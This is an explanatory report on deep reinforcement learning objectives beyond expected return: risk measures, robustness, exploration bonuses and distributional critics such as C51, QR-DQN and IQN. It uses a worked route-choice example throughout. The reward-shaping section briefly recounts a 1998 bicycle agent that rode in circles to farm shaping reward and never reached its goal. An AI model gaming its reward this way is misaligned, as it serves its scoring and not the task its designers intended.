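# Risk-sensitive, robust and exploration-based objectives in deep reinforcement learning

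## What expected return measures and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which allow the agent to work from inputs as large as the pixels of a video game. The standard goal is to maximise the average total reward. Researchers have proposed many other goals to replace or supplement that average, including measures of risk, protection against the worst case, and rewards for exploring or for keeping behaviour random. The changes each one makes are easiest to see by comparison with the standard goal and the way an agent learns to meet it.

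### Rewards, returns and values

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A policy gives, for each state, either a single action to take or a probability for every action. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

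The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

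The same policy can produce different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

In an example used throughout the rest of this report, an agent chooses one of three routes and gets its entire return from that choice. The safe route always gives a return of 8. The risky route gives 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, when there is an accident. The third route always gives 9, but the agent has never tried it. The risky route has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so an agent that maximises expected return and knows only the first two routes always takes the risky one.

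### How an agent learns the average

Most problems take many steps, and the agent cannot wait for the end of every run to find out what each action was worth. The Bellman equation gets round this by tying the value of one state to the value of the next. For the best possible policy it reads

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action that can follow it. Temporal-difference learning applies the same idea to estimates. After each step it shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

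V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

with η, the learning rate, setting how large a part.

If the current estimate for the risky route is 8.5 and η = 0.1, a good trip raises the estimate by 0.15, to 8.65, and an accident lowers it by 2.85, to 5.65. Good trips are nineteen times as common as accidents, but the downward step is nineteen times as large, so the steps cancel on average and the estimate hovers around 8.5. The accident affects the estimate only through this average. The same holds for neural networks trained in the usual way. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues point out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the usual squared-error loss pulls the prediction towards the expected value of its target, because the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared error. DQN, the deep Q-network of 2015, learned Atari games from pixels by training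 a network in this way to predict Q and mostly taking the action with the highest prediction.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it, use the returns to estimate which change in the network's parameters would raise the expected return, and make a small change in that direction. The estimates are noisy, and a common remedy is to work with the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

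which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the agent currently takes the safe and the risky route half the time each, V is 8.25, the safe route has an advantage of −0.25 and the risky route one of +0.25. Training therefore moves probability to the risky route until the safe one has almost none left.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a second network (the critic) that predicts returns, which helps identify actions that did better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how much each update can change the policy. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), actor-critic methods and policy-gradient methods without a critic dominate reinforcement learning for language models.

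### When the average is the wrong goal

There is a good case for maximizing expected return. An agent that makes a thousand trips by the risky route collects about 8,500 in total, and that total typically varies by only about 200, while a thousand safe trips bring exactly 8,000. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) accepts this reasoning when a policy runs many times and one party bears the total. The reasoning fails when someone has to live with a single outcome. Rigter's example is an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority.

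Options with very different risks can also have the same mean. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) describes two investments. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, while the second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, as does any random mixture of the two, but someone who cannot afford to lose more than 15 has good reason to choose the first.

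One possible fix is to change the rewards so that a loss of 20 counts for more. Li and Czarnecki discuss a version that penalizes any loss beyond 15 by an additional amount, the square of the excess. A loss of 20 then counts as −45, and the mean of the second investment drops to 0.5. The penalty also works for the three routes, where it lowers the risky route's mean to 7.25, below the safe route's 8. Li and Czarnecki doubt that it would work for a task such as driving, where many aims conflict and each needs its own balance of risk and performance.

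A deeper objection concerns Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a result that challenges this hypothesis. If two reward functions rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Risk aversion, as economists usually model it, needs a curved transformation of the return, in which each further unit of gain matters less than the last, and no ordinary reward function can produce one. Intuitively, whether a gamble is acceptable may depend on how much the agent has already won or lost, while an ordinary reward depends only on the present state and action.

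The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but Skalse and Abate note that it need not hold in a tree-shaped problem, where paths never rejoin after they split. The three routes form such a problem, which is why the squared penalty worked there. But choosing the penalty takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in another one. Adding the running total to the state also avoids the limitation, but it makes the problem larger. The theorem also assumes that rewards express a task only if they rank all policies correctly. If they only have to make one chosen policy the best, and that policy is deterministic and depends on the current state alone, suitable rewards always exist. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking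 of imperfect policies matters. Their argument seems right for deep reinforcement learning.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The risky route is dangerous because of chance in the environment, called aleatoric uncertainty, which learning cannot remove. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is random even to a player who knows the rules perfectly.

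The third route has no randomness. The agent avoids it because it does not know the outcome, which is called epistemic uncertainty, and one trip would remove that uncertainty. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness. More flips narrow down the probability of heads, but the next flip stays as random as before. Learning can also remove some dangers. The standard example in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a stationary obstacle, which an agent can always avoid once it knows where the obstacle is.

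The environment where the agent is used may also differ from the one where it was trained. Suppose the agent learned in a simulator with an accident rate of 5% and the real rate is 10%. The risky route's true mean is then 7, so the agent has chosen badly even by expected return. The routes break even at an accident rate of one in fifteen, so a fairly small error in the simulator is enough to cause this. Rigter counts this mismatch as epistemic uncertainty because it is a kind of ignorance about the real environment. It needs separate treatment because more training in the same simulator does not reduce it. After another million simulated trips, the agent would only have a more precise estimate of the simulator's incorrect 5% rate.

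Chance, ignorance and mismatch have different remedies. Designers address chance by replacing the mean return with a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction of returns, or the entropic objective, which averages an exponential of the return. They address ignorance through exploration, using a bonus that gives the agent extra reward for visiting what is new or poorly predicted. Robust training addresses mismatch by seeking the policy that does best in the worst of a set of plausible environments, called the uncertainty set.

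The boundaries between these objectives are loose. Rigter also applies CVaR to chance and ignorance together, and mentions that a risk-seeking agent may explore better. Robustness and risk aversion are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite actions. The most common robust objective still takes the mean within each environment. If the accident rate could be anything from 4% to 6%, the risky route's worst-case mean return is 8.2, and a robust agent of this kind takes that route despite the risk of an accident.

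### Changing the goal and helping the training

Designers use a risk measure or a worst-case objective to specify which policy they want. Someone who trains an agent on CVaR prefers the safe route and is willing to give up 0.5 of average return for it. Most exploration bonuses are instead meant to help the agent discover better options. Here, the bonus only has to get the agent to try the third route once. That route earns a higher return than the safe one on every trip, and has a better mean and worst case than the risky one, so an agent that knows about it needs no new preference to choose it.

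Such a bonus is one case of a wider practice, reward shaping. The agent trains on the task reward R plus an added signal F, and, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, the evaluation uses R alone. The danger is that F changes which policy is best. Bahrpeyma recalls a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 whose designers rewarded progress towards a goal: it learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward over and over, and did not reach the goal. One form of added signal avoids the problem. If Φ is a fixed score for each state and

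F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then over a run the terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can alter. The best policy stays the same. Ordinary novelty bonuses do not have this form, and they shrink as the agent learns, so the guarantee does not cover them. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend it to some signals that depend on what the agent has learned so far.

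Even routine engineering choices can change the objective. DQN clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to +1 so that it could use one learning rate across many games. On the three routes, clipping would turn rewards of 8 and 10 into 1, and −20 into −1. The safe route would then average 1 and the risky one 0.9, so the agent would take the safe route even though clipping was not meant to make it cautious.

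Success therefore means different things in the two cases. If a risk-averse agent's average return falls from 8.5 to 8, it has traded some return for safety, and the right test is whether the accidents have stopped. If an agent trained with an exploration bonus ends up at 8 where plain training reached 8.5, the bonus has failed, however many new states the agent visited. Some designs fit neither case, such as the agents Murphy describes that explore without any outside reward and have exploration as their goal.

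### How researchers score agents

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Atari games, whose scoring systems differ too much for a plain average. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines as

(A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's average score, R that of a random policy and H that of a human player. Random play gets 0 and the human gets 1. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, an agent with 2,100 points scores 2. The human yardstick is a convention: that paper takes its figures from professional game testers and calls them experts, while others speak of an average human.

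Summarising dozens of games in one figure raises a further problem, which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). A few easy games can dominate the mean. Two of the agents they compared scored above 50 on James Bond, where 1 is human-level, and on a set of 55 games that one result adds about 0.9 to the mean. The median, by contrast, can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on almost half the games. They recommend the interquartile mean: pool the scores from all games and training runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, that is the average of the middle 65 of 130 scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses this measure because agents master Breakout, Boxing and Krull so easily.

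Noise in the scores is still a serious problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a 26-game benchmark and found that median scores needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to stabilise, but most published results used three or five. The interquartile mean gave much narrower error ranges from the same number of runs. Some accepted rankings looked doubtful on re-examination. The error ranges for DQN, retrained with a newer optimiser, overlapped substantially with those for C51, an early agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns and that many had considered much better.

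A more basic limitation for studying risk is that these scores don't show how much returns vary between episodes. In the 26-game experiments, each run's score was itself an average over 100 evaluation episodes, so an agent on the risky route would score about 8.5 and rank above one that never had an accident.

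## Learning the whole distribution of returns

An ordinary critic predicts only the risky route's average return, 8.5, while a distributional critic predicts both possible returns, 10 and −20, and their probabilities. Researchers have worked with return distributions since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as risk-aware control. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that the distribution should be the main thing an agent learns, and introduced C51, a deep agent that learns it. Most later designs keep C51's basic update and change how the network represents the distribution.

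### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the return itself, a random quantity whose mean is Q(s, a). It satisfies

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′),

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the policy takes there. The small D stands for equality in distribution: both sides take the same values with the same probabilities. They need not be equal on any particular run. Two drivers who take the risky route on the same morning have returns that are equal in distribution, even if only one of them has an accident. The right-hand side combines three sources of chance, namely the reward, the next state and action, and everything that happens afterwards.

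Suppose the agent must pay a toll of 1 to reach the start of the risky route, and γ is 0.9. A return of 10 from the route becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the toll gate, and a return of −20 becomes −19. The probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.05, so the mean return from the gate is 6.65. The ordinary Bellman equation gives the same value (−1 + 0.9 × 8.5), because averaging both sides of the distributional equation always produces the ordinary one.

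### When repeated updates converge

To ask whether repeated updates lead to the right distribution, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which compares them quantile by quantile. In its simplest form it is the average gap,

W₁(F, G) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. The safe and risky routes differ by 28 on the worst 5% of outcomes and by 2 on the other 95%, so their distance is 3.3, although their means differ by only 0.5. Other versions give large gaps more weight, up to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is simply the largest gap (28 here).

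Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each update multiplies the largest Wasserstein error over all states and actions by at most γ. This holds because adding the same reward to two distributions leaves the gap between them unchanged, discounting multiplies the gap by γ, and mixing over next states cannot increase the largest error. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the correct return distributions from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates reduce the error to at most about half a percent of its initial size.

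The result depends on the choice of distance. Total variation, for example, compares only the probabilities of each outcome, so a guaranteed return of 8 is as far from a guaranteed 9 as from a guaranteed 900. Moving two different returns closer together therefore does not reduce the distance unless they become equal.

The guarantee fails for control, where the agent improves its policy as its estimates change. The means still converge to Q\* at the usual rate, but the distributions may not converge. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states and no discounting. From the first state the agent always moves to the second without reward. There it chooses between an action that gives 0 and a gamble that, with their ε set to 0.01, gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The gamble is better by 0.01 on average. If the critic predicts 0.99 or −1.01 for the gamble and is right about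 everything else, its Wasserstein error is 0.02. The next update then selects the action that gives 0 and predicts a certain return of 0 from the first state, although the true distribution there is still that of the gamble. The Wasserstein error at the first state is now 1, fifty times the original error, while the mean is off by only 0.01.

If the two actions have equal average returns, the prediction can even alternate forever between the certain 0 and the gamble, depending on how the agent breaks ties. This does not hurt an agent that maximizes only the mean return, but the difference between a certain 0 and a coin toss matters most for an agent meant to avoid risk. Bellemare and colleagues left open how often such instability arises in practice.

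### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

C51 stores each distribution as a histogram over 51 fixed possible returns, called atoms, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. Its network has 51 outputs per action, instead of DQN's one, and a softmax function turns each action's outputs into the probabilities of the atoms.

Training uses one observed transition at a time: a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. An older copy of the network, kept for stability as in DQN, predicts a histogram for every action available in s′. The algorithm picks the action a\* whose histogram has the highest mean. It then moves each atom z of that histogram to r + γz, which shrinks the histogram towards zero by the discount factor γ and shifts it by the reward r.

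The moved atoms almost never land on the fixed ones, so C51 has to project them back. Anything beyond −10 or 10 goes to the nearest end. Every other moved atom splits its probability between its two neighbours on the fixed grid, with the larger share going to the nearer one. In symbols, the target probability of atom i is

mᵢ = Σⱼ [1 − |clip(r + γzⱼ) − zᵢ| / Δz]₀¹ × pⱼ(s′, a\*),

where Δz is the spacing and the square brackets keep the share between 0 and 1.

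For example, if the atoms are at the integers, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the next state's return is certain to be 2, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Atom 3 is 0.2 away and receives 0.8 of the probability, and atom 2 is 0.8 away and receives 0.2. The mean is still 2.8, but the predicted return now has a variance of 0.16 even though the true return is certain. This error builds up over a long task. With atoms 0.4 apart and γ = 0.99, the standard deviation can reach about 1.4 even where nothing is random. This is consistent with what Bellemare and colleagues found in Atari games, which are deterministic. They were surprised that C51 often predicted smooth bell-shaped distributions there, and suspected that the discretisation was responsible.

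The last step adjusts the network to match the target, using the cross-entropy loss

−Σᵢ mᵢ log pᵢ(s, a).

In the worked case, a network that gives atoms 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69. The lowest possible loss, 0.50, comes from predicting 0.2 and 0.8.

C51 minimises cross-entropy, although its convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance. The agent observes only single samples, and minimising the average Wasserstein distance to them can give the wrong distribution. For example, if an outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, the prediction that minimises this average is 1 with certainty. Cross-entropy correctly leads to 0.6, but it ignores distances between atoms, so the penalty for misplaced probability is the same one atom away as forty atoms away. Later work narrowed the gap between the proof and the training loss by showing that the projected update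 is a contraction in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities.

The learned histograms can distinguish risky actions from safer ones. Bellemare and colleagues show a Space Invaders position in which three of the actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51 gives a return of 0 a substantial probability for these actions and almost none for the others.

### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

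*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an agent that reverses the earlier representation by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Its network predicts 200 returns per action, each with probability 1/200, and training moves them to the quantiles at levels 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975. QR-DQN therefore doesn't need to project onto a grid or have a range of returns chosen in advance.

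Training relies on quantile regression, a method from economics and statistics. Let u be the target minus the prediction. For the quantile at level τ the loss, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) writes it out, is

τ|u| if u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| if u is negative.

At τ = 0.1, a prediction that is too high by 1 has u = −1 and costs 0.9, while a prediction that is too low by 1 costs 0.1. The overestimate is nine times as expensive. (A sentence in the QR-DQN paper gives the two weights the other way round, but its own formula agrees with this one.)

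The update shows why the weights are lopsided. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.01 each time a return is above it and falls by 0.09 each time a return is below it. These steps balance when returns above the estimate are nine times as common as returns below it, which puts the estimate at the 0.1 quantile. The size of each step doesn't depend on how far the return is from the estimate. An accident that lowers the return by 2,000 therefore moves the estimate no further than one that lowers it by 20, whereas in ordinary temporal-difference learning it would move the estimate about a hundred times as far.

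The agent does not wait for complete returns. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the update for quantile i of m as

θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + (α/m) Σⱼ (τᵢ − 1[r + γθⱼ(s′) < θᵢ(s)]),

where α is the learning rate and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each quantile of the current state is compared with a target built from each quantile of the next, which makes 40,000 comparisons per transition when m is 200. QR-DQN also smooths the loss near zero by making it quadratic for errors of up to 1. A squared loss pulls towards an average, so the learned values are then only approximately quantiles, but this version scored slightly better on Atari (a median of 211% of the human score, against 199% for the strict loss).

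Dabney and colleagues tested the basic method on a small grid of two windy rooms, where they could estimate the true distribution from 1,000 simulated runs. After 10,000 episodes of training with 32 quantiles, the learned distribution was close to this estimate. They also proved that the exact version of the update, followed by projection onto quantiles, is a contraction in the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

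The sampled update needs a separate convergence proof because its small fixed-size steps do not approximate a contraction. Rowland and colleagues proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 for a fixed policy and a table of states, though there may be several possible limits. For example, with ten quantiles on the risky route, the lowest is at level 0.05, which is exactly the probability of an accident, so any value between −20 and 10 minimises its loss.

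In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse how much data the method needs. With m quantiles, T rounds of updates and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the error in the worst quantile shrinks in proportion to √(m/T), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires about twice as many rounds for the same accuracy. With a constant learning rate η, the error stops falling at a level proportional to √η. The analysis assumes a fixed policy, smooth reward distributions and a table in which every state is updated in every round, so its results are a guide for deep agents but are not guaranteed to hold for them.

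### IQN: any quantile on request

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that takes the level τ as an extra input instead of using a fixed list of quantiles. This implicit quantile network, or IQN, outputs the corresponding quantile for every action. For the risky route, a well-trained IQN outputs about −20 for τ = 0.03 and 10 for τ = 0.5. Feeding it a random τ between 0 and 1 produces a sample from the predicted return distribution.

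A single number is a weak input to a large network, so IQN first expands τ into 64 cosine waves, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. A small trainable layer turns these into a vector, which the network multiplies entry by entry with the features it extracts from the game screen. For each transition, the algorithm draws one set of random levels for the current state and another for the next, and applies the QR-DQN loss to all pairs. Because the levels change every time, the network has to learn the whole curve that maps levels to returns. Its accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, not on a preset number of quantiles.

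On six Atari games, eight samples in each set gave most of the long-term benefit. More samples for the current state mainly sped up early learning. Even with one sample in each set, where the loss has a single term like DQN's, the agent reached about three times DQN's score late in training.

IQN chooses an action by averaging 32 sampled returns for each option. Dabney and colleagues report from an informal check that the number of samples made little difference in Atari. It could matter more where rare outcomes are severe. On the risky route, 32 samples miss the accident about 19% of the time and include it three or more times about 21% of the time. Three or more accidents pull the sampled average below 8, so even a perfectly trained agent would choose the safe route on roughly one trip in five because of sampling noise. Drawing τ unevenly also makes it easy to give more weight to bad or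 good outcomes deliberately.

### Choosing a representation

| | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | 51 returns from −10 to 10 | 200 probability levels | number of levels to sample |
| Learned | probability of each return | return at each level | return at any level |
| Loss | cross-entropy | quantile regression | quantile regression |
| Preset value range | yes | no | no |
| Typical distortion | clipped extremes, added spread | very rare outcomes vanish | sampling noise when acting |

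The value range is the most awkward setting to choose for a categorical critic such as C51. The standard range of −10 to 10 clips the risky route's −20 to −10, which raises its predicted mean from 8.5 to 9. That does not change the preferred route, but if an accident gave a return of −60, the true mean would be 6.5, below the safe route's 8, and the critic would still predict 9. A very wide range spaces the atoms too far apart. If 51 atoms cover −1,000 to 1,000, they are 40 apart, and the critic represents the safe route's certain 8 as a 20% chance of 40 and an 80% chance of 0.

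Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the network learn both ends of the range during training. One term penalises a wide range, and another pushes the ends outwards when too much of the target falls beyond them. On continuous-control tasks, the method matched a fixed range in most cases and did better in several, notably with simulated humanoids. They also found that no single fixed range suits every policy the agent passes through, which makes sense, since returns change a good deal as the agent improves. Their critic is not distributional, because it uses HL-Gauss, which spreads an ordinary single-number target over neighbouring bins in a bell shape. The designer sets the width of that bell relative to the bins, so the width carries no information about risk. Learned ends should also work in C51, but these experiments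 do not test that.

In the five games where Bellemare and colleagues varied the number of atoms, more atoms always helped C51, and too few led to poor play. A critic with few quantiles can miss a rare outcome completely. On the risky route, five quantiles sit at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where the return is always 10, so the critic predicts a mean of 10 and no accidents. With 200 quantiles, ten are at −20 and the mean is 8.5, which is correct, but the critic would still miss anything with a probability below 0.25%.

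The quantile loss does not keep the quantiles in order, so the prediction for level 0.3 may be higher than the one for level 0.4. Cheng and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their theory. Such crossings don't affect the mean, but they are a problem when a designer uses the lowest-numbered outputs as the worst 10% of returns. Sorting the outputs first is a simple remedy.

C51 trained at roughly 75% of DQN's speed in the original implementation. QR-DQN adds many pairwise comparisons, and with IQN the builder can choose how many to make. The added computation is larger when there are several critics or when each prediction takes many steps, as in some actor-critic designs.

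### Distributional critics in actor-critic methods

C51, QR-DQN and IQN compare every available action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison because the actor proposes an action and the critic only has to show how to improve it. Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients*, introduced D4PG, an actor-critic method with a C51-style critic. Its actor follows the gradient of the mean of the predicted distribution. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework with its own version of D4PG, notes that the actor's loss hardly changes because the critic's output only needs to be averaged.

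Barth-Maron and colleagues also removed the components of D4PG one at a time. On a suite of simulated control tasks, looking five steps ahead instead of one brought the largest gain. The distributional critic arguably brought the next largest, especially on hard tasks such as making a humanoid run, but it made almost no difference on a manipulation task. A critic built from a mixture of bell curves did worse than the histogram and was harder to tune.

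Truncated quantile critics (TQC) use the return distribution to correct overestimated action values. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overrates. If two actions are both worth 8 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the higher estimate averages 8.5. When such estimates are used in the training targets, the error spreads to earlier states. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower prediction, but this gives only coarse control over how much the estimate is reduced.

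In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) train five critics that each predict 25 quantiles of the return. To build a target, their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), pools and sorts all 125 predictions for the next state and discards the highest, typically ten of them (about 8%). Each critic then learns the quantiles of the remaining values. The actor uses the plain average of all 125 predictions, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and truncating again would correct for overestimation twice. On the simulated running task HalfCheetah, TQC reached an average return of about 18,100, compared with 15,100 for the best of the three other methods tested.

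That improvement takes extra computing and some tuning. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the number of discarded quantiles separately for each environment, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses how sensitive TQC is to this number. Truncation also penalises real variability, not just error. Even with a perfectly accurate critic, cutting the top 8% of the risky route's distribution lowers its mean from 8.5 to about 8.4, while the safe route stays at 8. TQC can therefore make an agent slightly cautious even when caution isn't intended.

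Histogram critics also overestimate returns. To counter this, *D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains two of them and builds the target from the entire distribution of whichever has the lower mean. Its actor is a diffusion model, a network that produces its output by removing noise step by step.

Others have tried diffusion models as critics. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, argue that a plain diffusion critic fails because small errors add up through repeated Bellman updates until every predicted distribution is a bell curve. Their version starts from a quantile level, as IQN does, and learns a path from it to the matching return. They train it with the quantile loss plus a second term that ties each prediction to the sorted target samples, which makes quantile crossings less common but does not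 rule them out. They also discard the top quantiles, as in TQC. In simulated robot control, their critic outperformed earlier distributional ones, but each prediction takes several steps, and the actor has to be trained through those steps.

A distributional critic is not always worth adding. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robots that keep a pretrained policy fixed and learn only small corrections to it. The critic was poor at detecting the effects of these corrections, and normalising the signals inside its network solved much of the problem. Ma and colleagues concluded that a distributional loss was unnecessary because the corrections mostly shifted the mean return.

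### What the agent does with the distribution

In their standard form, all these agents still try to maximize the average return. C51 and QR-DQN choose the action with the highest predicted average, and IQN does too unless someone changes how it samples τ. The actors in D4PG and TQC are trained to increase the average of their critics' predictions. Even a perfectly trained C51, with a range of returns wide enough to include −20, would correctly predict the 5% chance of that return and still take the risky route because its average is higher.

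The width of a predicted distribution reflects randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not how much the agent has left to learn. Bellemare and colleagues emphasise this distinction, and Dabney and colleagues also make it in the IQN paper. Some of this randomness comes from what the agent cannot observe. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal registers that do not appear on the screen, and C51 learned to predict two separate peaks. More training would not merge them, because the network never receives the information in those registers.

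The untried third route always gives the same return, so its correct distribution has zero width. Before the first trip, the critic's prediction for it depends only on the network's random initial weights and whatever the network has learned from the other two routes. The predicted distribution may be narrow or wide, but neither width would indicate that the route is worth trying.

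## Why distributional critics improve scores

Distributional agents such as C51 normally choose actions using only the mean return, yet they have usually scored higher than agents that learn only the mean. Bellemare and colleagues found this surprising. The reason matters in practice because, if the gain is a side effect of how these critics train, there may be a simpler way to get it.

### The original result

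On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a mean of 701% of the human score and a median of 178%, compared with 228% and 79% for DQN. After 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual training, it had overtaken fully trained DQN on 45 of the games. However, a single game can change the mean substantially. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1,010% because some episodes of Atlantis had run past the usual 30-minute limit. Correcting that game lowered the mean by 309 percentage points and left the median unchanged. The gap between C51 and DQN also looked much less certain after Agarwal and colleagues retrained DQN with a newer optimiser.

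Bellemare and colleagues suggested several explanations, all of which depend on the network being approximate. Learning a distribution might reduce "chattering", where the policy keeps switching between actions because its estimates are unstable. When the agent cannot see everything, as in Pong, two separate outcomes may be a steadier target than their average. Predicting the probability of every return also gives the network extra tasks, from which it may learn useful features. The fixed range of returns builds in an assumption about which values are plausible. Finally, cross-entropy may be easy to minimise, which would help any critic trained by classification, whether or not it learns the distribution of returns.

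### Same seed, same behaviour

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared two learners that receive exactly the same experience. One stores a mean for each state and action in a table, and the other stores a distribution. The second learner mixes its old distribution with the new target:

P ← (1 − α)P + αP_target.

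The mean of a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of their means. With α = 0.1, an accident on the risky route moves a tenth of the probability to −20 and lowers the mean from 8.5 to 0.9 × 8.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.65, the same value that ordinary temporal-difference learning gives. Projecting the updated distribution onto fixed atoms also preserves the mean, provided the atoms' range covers every possible return. The distributional and ordinary learners therefore always estimate the same means, choose the same actions and collect the same data.

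An experiment in a 12 × 12 grid confirmed this. With the same random seed, a distributional agent that updated cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning. A version that updated the probability of each atom performed better on some seeds and worse on others. Thus, when values are stored in a table, learning the distribution does not in itself make the value estimates less noisy or help the agent find better actions.

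Lyle and colleagues next tried two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a double pendulum. When the agents used fixed features and a linear output, the C51-style agent learned more slowly than the DQN-style one and its performance dropped more when there were few features. When a two-layer neural network learned the features, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same level. A third agent predicted a distribution without a softmax and minimised the squared Cramér distance. With the neural network, it did worse than C51, and much worse on the double pendulum. This suggests that C51's advantage depended on its softmax and loss, not just on combining a deep network with a distribution.

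### Keeping the loss without the distribution

C51 differs from DQN in both what it predicts and the loss it uses. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) separated these two changes. It kept DQN's target, the single number y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), but turned it into a histogram so that the network could learn it with cross-entropy. The agent uses the mean of the predicted histogram as its value estimate.

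The simplest such histogram is called two-hot. If y lies between the neighbouring bins zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁, their probabilities are

pᵢ = (zᵢ₊₁ − y) / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) and pᵢ₊₁ = (y − zᵢ) / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ).

C51's projection splits each atom in the same way, so the mean stays equal to y. (The formula printed in *Stop Regressing* swaps the two weights. With bins at the integers, that would turn a target of 2.8 into a mean of 2.2. Lyle and colleagues print the correct version.)

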